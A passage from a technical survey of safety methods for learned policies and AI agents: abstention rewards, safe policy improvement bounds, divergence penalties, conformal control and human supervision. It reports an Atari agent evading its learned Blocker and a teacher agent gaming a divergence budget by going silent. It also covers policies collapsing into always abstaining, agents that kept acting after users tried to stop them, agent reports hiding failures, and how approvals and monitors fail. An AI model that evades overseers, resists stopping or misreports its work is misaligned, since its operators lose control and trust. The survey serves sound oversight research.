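In the Simplex architecture, a separate switch decides when to use the backup. Arora and colleagues instead train one policy to attempt a task or, when the attempt is likely to fail, choose a safe option. The policy receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and a value c between 0 and 1 for the safe option. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is p, so the best policy attempts the task when p is above c and otherwise takes the safe option.

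Suppose c is 0.4, and half the tasks have an 80% chance of success while the others have 10%. Attempting only the easier tasks and taking the safe option on the rest gives an average reward of 0.6, compared with 0.45 for attempting everything and 0.4 for always taking the safe option. But early in training, the policy may succeed on only 20% of either kind. The safe option then gives a higher average reward on every task, and a policy that learns to always choose it gets no further practice at the tasks.

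Once a policy almost always takes the safe option, standard training makes it hard to change that behavior. Arora and colleagues prove that if one outcome has probability q, the training signal is at most proportional to 1 − q. When the policy takes the safe option 99.9% of the time, this limit is a thousandth of its maximum.

They tested different rewards on a small neural network in a maze, where it could try to reach a goal or go to a safe square that was easy to reach. With c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.2, it mostly chose the safe square and sometimes reached the goal, but soon stopped improving. With every tested value of 0.3 or more, it always chose the safe square.

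Language models also went to extremes. With c = 0.4, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to answer "I don't know" to every mathematics problem in training. A larger model that played Minesweeper with c = 0.5 always took the safe option, avoiding mines without completing the board. When Arora and colleagues instead tied the reward for "I don't know" to the model's current success rate, two mathematics models ended up giving this answer less than 0.5% of the time. A reward that ranks outcomes correctly is therefore not enough to make a model choose sensibly between them.

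Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a policy that almost never succeeds still gets a strong signal to attempt the task. The proof applies to the exact training signal, but a program has to estimate that signal from a limited number of attempts. If none of them succeeds, the program has no example of success to learn from. In the maze with c = 0.8, training with 16 or 32 attempts per update still collapsed to always choosing the safe square, but training with 64 did not.

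On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced a model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. In Minesweeper, training that rewarded only success led to errors in 17.0% of games and successes in 67.4%. With c = 0.5, errors fell to 6.0% and successes rose to 77.4%.

Despite these large improvements, the model is not a trusted switch. The AIME figures imply that at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, where an agent may have to undo many earlier actions before it is safe to stop. The same network also both attempts the task and estimates its chance of success, so an error that makes the estimate too high can lead it to attempt a task when it should take the safe option. Engineers can still put a separate switch around such a model,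 and the switch would have to act less often because the model already declines some tasks it would fail.

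## Keeping the learned policy close to a trusted one

Engineers can also use a trusted policy all the time, without waiting for an alarm, by limiting how far the learned policy may depart from it. The protection depends on how they measure that departure, and on whether they have the trusted policy itself or only a copy learned from examples.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, describe a method known as SPIBB that improves a baseline policy using only records of its past behaviour:

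1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold N.
3. Give each marked action the same probability as the baseline does.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. Recalculate the values and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Suppose in one state the baseline flies north 50% of the time, flies east 45% and hovers 5%. The records contain 1,000 visits to this state, and N is 100. Hovering occurs only about 50 times, which is below N, so the new policy also hovers 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time, it flies north or east, whichever has the higher estimated value.

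The new policy keeps the probability of hovering at 5% even if hovering looks bad in the few records. Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant in which the new policy is allowed to lower the probability of a marked action but not raise it. This variant has no guarantee, yet it was even safer in their experiments.

For the original version, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected total reward is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

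ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ) − G

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is a limit on the size of the expected total reward, and γ is the discount factor. G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the model estimated from the data. The theorem assumes that the engineers know the baseline's probabilities. Galesloot and colleagues note that the engineers can estimate them from the records instead, but this adds another source of error.

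### How much data the bound needs

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) applies the bound to Wet Chicken, a small test problem. A boat with five possible actions moves on a river of 25 cells. It earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, but returns to the start if it goes over. The baseline policy scores 29.5, a random policy 20.7 and the best possible policy 43.1.

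Suppose the engineers accept a loss of 8, which would leave the boat at 21.5, barely better than random paddling. G is unknown in advance, so they leave it out and solve for N:

N = 32 · V² · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) / (ζ² · (1 − γ)²)

With V = 20, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, N is about 2.07 million. The policy may change an action's probability in a cell only after the records contain that many examples of the action in that cell. Covering all 125 cell-action pairs would take at least 258 million recorded steps.

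In practice, researchers usually choose N by hand. Scholl and colleagues got the best performance in Wet Chicken with N = 7. With that value, the formula allows a loss of about 4,300, although total rewards in this problem range only from 0 to 80.

Even the printed formulas need checking. Scholl and colleagues state δ = 0.05, but their N of 1,832,114 matches δ = 0.95. Their formula also omits the square on V, so an engineer who used it as printed would collect only a twentieth of the necessary data.

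*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduced the requirement without changing the algorithm. Its proof treats an action with many possible results as a chain of steps with two possible results each. N then grows with the logarithm of the number of states, rather than roughly in proportion to that number as in the older bound. For Wet Chicken, N falls to about 1.2 million. For a problem with 2,500 states and all other values unchanged, it falls from about 140 million to 1.9 million.

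Engelen and colleagues reduce the data needed further by pooling records. If a drone has the same probability of slipping in each of 50 cells, 100 trials in each cell count as 5,000 trials for estimating that probability. In their tests, pooling and two ways of ruling out useless actions in advance together cut the data needed by several orders of magnitude. But pooling adds the assumption that the probabilities are equal, which is false if one of the cells lies in a windy gap between buildings.

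### A safety proof that did not hold

SPIBB either fixes an action's probability or frees it completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a softer rule, which they called provably safe. Each state gets an error budget ε, and the new policy π may differ from the baseline b as long as

Σ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − b(a | s)| ≤ ε

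where the sum runs over the actions and e is an estimate of the error for each pair, proportional to one over the square root of its count. Moving 5% of the probability between two actions with errors of 0.1 and 0.9 uses up 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.05 of the budget.

Scholl and colleagues showed that the guarantee does not hold. It assumes that the average error at the next step is always less than 1/γ times the error at the present step, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a state has one action, which leads with equal probability to one of two final states. If the records contain 100 visits to the first state and 50 to each final state, the error at the next step is √(100/50), or 1.41, times the present one. With γ = 0.95, the assumption requires this ratio to be below about 1.05. In their random test problems with γ above 0.6, the assumption never held for every state-action pair.

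Nadjahi and colleagues' second theorem avoids this assumption but has other problems. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a value computed from an estimated model, and such a value is not an average of independent observations. The theorem also requires the new policy to look at least as good as the baseline in every state, which the soft algorithms do not ensure.

Scholl and colleagues corrected the theorem by using averages of the recorded total rewards, and changed the algorithm to meet the extra condition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is then at most ε · G / (1 − γ), where G is now a limit on the size of the total reward. The theorem still assumes that the records are independent, which is false when they are overlapping stretches of one long run.

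In Wet Chicken, the guarantee again allows a loss of 8, with ε = 0.01 and G = 40. After 5,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of 10,000 runs averaged 29.6, almost the same as the baseline. After a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a tighter error estimate. The guaranteed minimum was 21.5 in every case, and no run fell below it. Scholl and colleagues conclude that the guarantees become useful only with huge amounts of data.

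This case shows that a guarantee can fail because its proof is wrong, even if the engineers have made no mistake about their machine. At least two later works had repeated the claim that the soft method was provably safe. An assessor's estimate of P(A) should therefore account for the chance of an error in the proof. One easy check is to search for later papers that examine the theorem. A theorem prover can catch a faulty derivation, but not a false assumption.

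The soft algorithm did not become more dangerous when its proof failed. In the experiments it performed slightly better than the corrected version, and the best algorithm in the family had no proof. An engineer who had chosen the soft algorithm for its test results would have lost little, but there was no basis for relying on its guaranteed figure.

### The divergence penalty in language-model training

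In RLHF, the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that CPO uses to limit its updates. For a new policy π and a reference policy ρ, it is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / ρ(a) )

Training then maximizes the expected reward minus λ times this divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model was trained on answers similar to the reference model's, so its scores are more likely to be accurate for answers close to those.

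If the new policy always takes an act to which the reference gives probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q), in units called nats. The divergence is 6.9 nats when q = 1/1,000 and infinite when q = 0. A finite limit on the divergence therefore completely rules out acts that the reference never takes.

It protects much less against acts that are merely rare. If the reference model causes some harm with probability one in a million, and the limit is 1 nat for the whole task, the new policy can cause that harm with a probability of up to about 9.5%.

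### When the trusted policy is only imitated

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the reference model is usually only an imitation of the people whose behaviour we trust. Suppose a human demonstrator would never take a certain act, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 because it has too little data to rule the act out. The divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator is 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. But the penalty for a policy that always takes that act is 6.9 nats when measured against the imitator, whereas it would be infinite if measured against the demonstrator.

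When λ = 1 and the alternatives all earn the same reward, the best policy under the penalty takes the forbidden act half the time if that act earns 6.9 more than they do, and about 96% of the time if it earns 10 more.

More data would reduce the 1 in 1,000 in familiar situations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it may help very little in new ones. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument is as follows:

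1. Take any hypothesis about how the demonstrator behaves, and any event that has never happened before.
2. Another hypothesis says that the demonstrator behaves in the same way until that event, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
3. Both hypotheses fit all the past data equally well, so no amount of it can separate them.
4. If the second program is only n bits longer than the first, the imitator gives it about 2^−n times as much weight.
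5. A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes reward therefore pays at most about n bits of divergence, however long it continues.

If n is 20, the penalty is about 14 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. It is low only if the event and the reward-maximizing policy are both simple to describe. As the data grow, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly.

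No real language model is this ideal imitator. To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the reference. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded positive, and an empty reply counted as neutral. The whole conversation had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats.

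The agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. It used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences. By then silence had become the pattern, so further silences added little divergence. Another language model preferred the untrained teacher to the agent with a 20-nat budget in 88.7% of paired conversations. In longer conversations with the same budget, silences were at least as frequent, although the divergence per word was lower. Engineers should therefore limit divergence over a whole task, because a per-word limit can permit a lasting change in behavior.

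Silence is a mild failure, and the experiment used only a few training runs with a model that is now old. It supports the claim that an agent can stay close to an imitator and still adopt simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, but it does not test whether an agent would exploit the same weakness to escape human control, the outcome that most concerns Cohen and colleagues.

### An imitator that asks for help

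Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. Under one, the demonstrator brakes with probability 0.7 and steers with probability 0.3. Under the other, it does each with probability 0.5. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

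As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the imitator never gives an act a higher probability than the demonstrator would. The penalty is then at least as strict as if the engineers had the demonstrator's own policy, and it is again infinite for the forbidden act in the earlier example. The true hypothesis remains with probability at least 1 − δ if the threshold for dropping a hypothesis is below δ times the true hypothesis's initial weight. If that weight was one in a billion and δ is 1%, the threshold must be below one in 100 billion. The imitator then has to keep many hypotheses, and the more they disagree, the more often it asks.

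A person therefore has to be available, possibly for a long time. Under the theorem, the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so requests become rarer, but there may still be many. For example, a probability of t^−0.4 at step t would meet this condition and lead to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Other theorems about mentors make different assumptions about the person who answers.

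Nobody has tested the method yet, because the exact calculation is impossible and there is no accepted approximation. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the models might miss the same hypothesis. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people.

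### Errors in the reward

A penalty can fail even when the reference policy is exactly the trusted one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a learned reward that equals the true value of an answer plus a heavy-tailed error, meaning an error whose extreme values are rare but not extremely rare.

Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². A new policy can raise this chance to 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to its average reward:

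| Reward level t | Chance under the reference | Chance under the new policy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

The penalty for the same gain shrinks as the level rises. If the extreme rewards come entirely from errors, the new policy earns a much higher average reward than the reference but is no better by the true measure. If the error is light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, a policy that stays very close to the reference can gain only a little reward.

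Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models and found mostly light tails, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for inputs with very high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats away from the trusted one and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. So the problem may not affect these models, but engineers should check that their own reward models have light tails too.

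Another option is to cap the reward, which removes the heavy tail. This does not solve the problem of imitation, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem already assumes a reward between 0 and 1.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty. They assume that the learned reward, or proxy, has a correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. If both rewards are measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

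true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It equals the average ratio of how often the new policy visits a state and action to how often the reference does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.2) / 0.8 = 1. If χ² is 25 instead, the lower bound is −1.25, so the policy may have become worse.

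For rare actions, this penalty is far larger than the KL penalty. The table shows the penalty for always taking a given action in a single decision.

| Probability under the reference | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 999,999 |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the policies visit each state as well as which actions they choose there. In a simulated diabetes task, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions close to the reference policy's, but over time the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range.

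In that task, the true score was −72.6 for the reference policy and −599 after training without a penalty. With a KL penalty on actions it was −73.4, and with a chi-squared penalty on visits to states and actions it was −47.6. For a language model, where the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, the chi-squared penalty did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81). These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen by the true reward. Engineers do not normally have the true reward, so they would have to estimate r by asking experts to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour.

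### Setting the distance from measured harm

A developer who chooses a penalty strength does not learn from it how much harm the new policy will cause. *Conformal Policy Control* starts from the permitted harm and works out the distance. It works as follows:

1. Run a safe policy and record the harm from each action on a scale from 0 to B.
2. For a cap β, build a mixed policy. It gives each action the smaller of the new policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, rescaled so that the total is 1.
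3. Estimate the mixed policy's average harm from the safe policy's records by importance sampling.
4. Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible harm.
5. Raise β from near zero for as long as the estimate stays within the permitted risk α.

Suppose the safe policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the new policy gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. With β = 2, capping each of the new policy's probabilities at twice the safe policy's gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.02, which become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09 after rescaling. The third action's probability falls from 80% to about 9%. That is still about nine times its probability under the safe policy, so the final ratio can exceed β.

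The imaginary record limits how far the policy can move even if nothing has gone wrong. With 1,000 harmless records whose weights add up to about 1,000, α = 5% and B = 1, no weight can exceed about 53. An action that the safe policy takes 0.1% of the time can then reach a probability of about 5%.

By the theorem, the expected harm is at most α + max(α, B − α) · ε, where ε is the relative change in the chosen β if one record were different. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the safe policy's own risk is at most α, that both policies' probabilities are known, and that the situations the system meets do not change. It also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute. The published program approximates them and estimates the largest weight from samples, so it may miss a rare action whose weight is larger.

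In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraint. The method kept this share near the chosen level α, and with α above 0.6 the search found slightly better sequences because it wasted fewer trials. A violation rate that high is acceptable when a violation wastes a laboratory test, but not when it injures someone. The guarantee also covers only the average over all situations, so the risk for one group of patients may be far above α.

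Importance sampling also requires the safe policy to vary its behaviour, and no value of β lets a drone try an action that its tested controller never takes. Scholl and colleagues had the same problem in Wet Chicken, where they had to make the baseline act at random part of the time to get any data about other actions. Engineers who add randomness to a trusted controller must show that it is still safe.

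## Asking humans to supervise and intervene

Backup controllers and trusted policies work only in situations their designers prepared for. A person may recognize a danger that nobody foresaw, so many safety plans rely on a human supervisor. The supervisor can have three roles.

| Role | What the person does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Watches every action and replaces dangerous ones before they take effect | The person misses no dangerous action and is faster than the system |
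| Answering | Tells the agent what to do when it asks | The agent recognizes when to ask, and the answer is right |
| Stopping | Ends the operation after noticing a problem | The stop works, comes before the harm and leaves the system in a safe state |

A drone that makes 100 decisions a second acts too fast for a person to block individual actions. A person may still be able to respond to its requests for guidance if it can hover while it waits, or to stop it if a backup controller can land it.

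### Blocking every catastrophic action

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested blocking on three Atari games. Their method has three phases:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game and replaces every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent receives a penalty each time.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these decisions which actions the person would block. The researchers set its threshold so that it blocks too much rather than too little.
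3. The person leaves, the game runs at normal speed, and the Blocker oversees the agent from then on.

Losing an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the agent's paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. The agent could avoid each of these at the last moment, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the game.

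Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the method, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Deaths still occurred in Road Runner, but their rate fell fiftyfold, from about 5,000 per million frames to about 100.

Saunders and colleagues also tried the penalty without the blocking in Pong and Road Runner. They made the penalty larger than any total reward the agent could earn, yet the agent never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer got examples of what happened there, and further training could erase what it had learned. The probability it gave to the catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30%. A long safe record is therefore a poor reason to remove the Blocker while the agent is still learning.

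The Road Runner agent found a way around its first Blocker. Agents in this game tend to learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let its pursuer, the Coyote, catch it there. The Blocker did not recognize this as a death, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

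A learning agent can find errors in its overseer whenever those errors lead to more reward. There are fewer errors to find when the catastrophe is simple. In Pong, for example, the Blocker stopped even an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

### The cost of the labels

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a short formula:

cost = seconds per label × number of labels

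The number of labels is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker, multiplied by the number of observations the person must label to find each one. In Pong, each label took 0.8 seconds, training the Blocker required 120 catastrophic examples, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic. Labeling therefore took 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the agent had been that careful from the start, supervision would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or 111 days without a break, even though the rule to learn would still have been simply to stay away from the bottom of the screen. Examples of bad behavior take longer to collect as the agent gets safer.

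Some catastrophes also take an agent a long time to encounter. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can fall off ledges, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a human would have to watch for two and a half years. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments.

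Saunders and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the time people spend supervising. An agent could look for catastrophes early in training, perhaps in a simulator, so that the person labels fewer harmless observations. People could also explain what makes an action dangerous, so that the Blocker needs fewer examples. Or the person could take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory. But then the system's safety depends on an algorithm that decides when to call the person back, and they note that this algorithm must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

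### Later attempts to save human time

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses catastrophes that have become unavoidable by the time a supervisor would notice them. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the environment. Before each action, it uses the model to simulate several steps ahead, and a group of Blockers trained on human judgements checks the predicted states. If the danger is too high, a planner chooses another action. The method led to fewer catastrophes than the alternatives tested in five simulated tasks, including one in which a puck could not always avoid a barrier at the last moment. It needs an accurate model as well as accurate Blockers. If the model wrongly predicts that the puck will stop in time, the Blockers will have only safe states to check.

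Other work tries to reduce how often a person takes over a real robot during training. As *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes, HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how unfamiliar and how risky the situation is. The original *UniIntervene* (2026) instead uses examples of past human interventions to train a model to detect when the robot is making no progress and to correct it. This substantially reduced human interventions on several object-handling tasks. *UniIntervene++* also learns when to return control to the robot's policy, and keeps human takeover as a backstop.

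These savings are weak evidence of safety, because most of the interventions they replace are not emergencies. *UniIntervene* concludes that slow, unproductive exploration, rather than catastrophic failure, accounts for most of the human effort in such training. A supervisor who no longer has to free a stuck gripper every few minutes may also be less attentive when a dangerous movement occurs.

### Why an agent cannot simply ask less and less

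A mentor can tell the agent which action to take in the Heaven or Hell problem. Ideally, the agent would ask often at first and rarely later. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that this is not safe in general. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, the probability of a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even though the mentor would never cause one.

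The proof constructs an environment in which the agent learns only from the mentor's answers:

1. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and this range consists of equal sections.
2. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk. The safe action can differ from section to section without any pattern, so an answer about one section gives no information about the others.
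3. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and greatest in the middle, so it never changes abruptly.
4. There are far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than steps. The agent has to guess in most sections and returns to each of them many times.

Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections have no answer, so the agent guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on half of them, or 450,000. If the risk of catastrophe changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, a wrong action has an average risk of one in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−450,000/40,000), or one in 77,000.

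### When asking less often is safe

The same paper shows that an agent can safely ask less often under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy must be learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known class of rules simple enough for a standard algorithm to predict after a limited number of mistakes. For example, a doctor who orders a scan for every spot above a certain size follows a rule with only one number to learn. By contrast, the environment in the proof has a separate fact to learn for every section, and the number of sections can grow without limit.

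The other assumption, called local generalization, is that knowledge transfers between similar situations. If the agent takes the mentor's action from one situation and uses it in another at distance x, the risk is at most L·x higher than if it had asked the mentor, where L is a constant.

The agent then works as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor gave that answer.
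3. If the distance to that situation is more than ε, it asks the mentor and follows the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the predicted action.
5. It also asks at random times to improve its predictions.

Each wrong prediction adds at most L·ε of risk, so the total added risk is at most L·ε times the number of wrong predictions. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. For T steps and situations described by n numbers, they set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and ask roughly T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions. Covering the range of situations takes about 1/εⁿ = T^(2n/(2n+2)) more questions. This is fewer than the number of random questions, so the total number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

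The number of wrong predictions grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying it by ε gives T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the total added risk falls towards zero. The reward the agent loses compared with the mentor grows about as fast as the number of questions, so the average loss per step also falls towards zero.

These rates can be very slow. The table ignores the constants in the bound.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Questions in a million steps | Steps until the agent asks on only 10% of them |
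|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 320,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10²² |

A drone's situation takes ten numbers to describe, three each for position, velocity and orientation and one for battery charge, so n = 10. At 100 decisions a second, 10²² steps would take about three trillion years. The constants can make the bound worse. One is the diameter of the range of situations raised to the power n, which is 1,024 for a diameter of 2.

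The bound on risk is also loose. It contains a factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With L = 1 and a policy class of the lowest complexity, it allows an added risk of about 0.44 for n = 1 and 7.4 for n = 10, again ignoring constants. The second figure is above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for n = 10.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, and the agent must observe everything relevant. They suggest that records of the mentor's past decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent has to ask. The theorems show that an agent can safely become self-sufficient under the paper's assumptions, but not that a real drone could do so in its lifetime.

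### Is the mentor competent?

The theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so any risk in the mentor's own decisions remains. If each of the mentor's actions has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million steps is 63%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor is available for an application, it may be better to avoid that application.

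Human corrections are often no better than what the machine was about to do. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, taking over when it seemed to be failing or making too little progress. The researchers estimated that the person's action would lead to a better result than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the group of corrections. The experiment measured progress on a task, so these people might have been more reliable at preventing a collision. But the results are a good reason to test a mentor's skill rather than assume it.

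The mentor's skill can also decline as the agent asks for help less often, whereas the theorems assume that the mentor's policy stays the same. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people lose skills they hand over to automation. It cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators of highly automated systems get little practice and are then least prepared when they have to intervene. An agent that rarely asks may therefore have a worse mentor by the time it meets a new danger. The agent's operators can counter this by having mentors do some of the work themselves and by testing them regularly.

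### Is the mentor available and attentive?

In the theorems, the mentor answers every question with the same care, but people who face many requests tend to stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

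According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. The website Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic used commands known to be dangerous. People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

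If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a million commands would include 1,000 dangerous ones. At these rates, people would let through 864 of them and the classifier 110. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer sessions without interruptions, but the difference is so large that an assessor should not count routine approval by a person as strong protection. The classifier can't replace a guarantee either, because it misses about one dangerous command in nine, and a Blocker that has to prevent every catastrophe must be nearly perfect.

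People may pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of these rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognize their own fatigue, and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions.

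### Does the question come in time?

In the theorems, the agent can wait for an answer before it acts. A surgical robot may be able to pause, but a car on a motorway keeps moving while it waits. If the agent doesn't recognize that it needs help, the person also has to notice the problem before intervening.

*ValueFormer* (2026) trains a failure detector for robots on records of when human operators took over. Operators react some time after the action that caused the problem, so the method places the start of each failure 1.5 seconds before the takeover. It also leaves out the preceding 3.5 seconds, when it is unclear whether the robot was already failing. The 1.5 seconds is the delay the researchers chose to allow for, not a measured reaction time. The vehicle in the earlier dry-road example would travel 30 metres in that time and another 40 while braking, so the operator would have to notice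 the danger at least 70 metres away.

Software agents can leave people even less time to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies real incidents involving AI agents and finds that users had little or no time to do so in 54 of 60 cases. Some agents finished the harmful actions before anyone could have reacted. A collection of incidents leaves out the cases in which a person prevented the harm, so it can't show how often supervision fails. But it does show that watching an agent's work helps little when one command can delete a database. The agent should need approval before running such a command, or engineers should make it reversible.

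### Does stopping work?

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also reports that in 17 of 42 cases, the agent's actions or their effects continued after users tried to intervene. An instruction to stop is just another input to the agent's policy, and nothing guarantees the policy will follow it. A stop is more reliable if it works from outside the agent, for example by revoking the agent's passwords or ending its program. Engineers should test the stop while the agent is busy, including when the agent has started other programs that could keep running without it.

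Like a backup controller, a stop must leave the system in a safe state. For example, a software agent may have scheduled a payment that goes through after the agent has stopped. Engineers should therefore specify, for each stage of the task, what the stop does and how long it takes.

### Does the mentor see what matters?

A mentor can answer well only if they can see the relevant information. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can review them, and that an agent's report may hide a failure. They cite evidence that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

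*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six participants each used the agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the supplied tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

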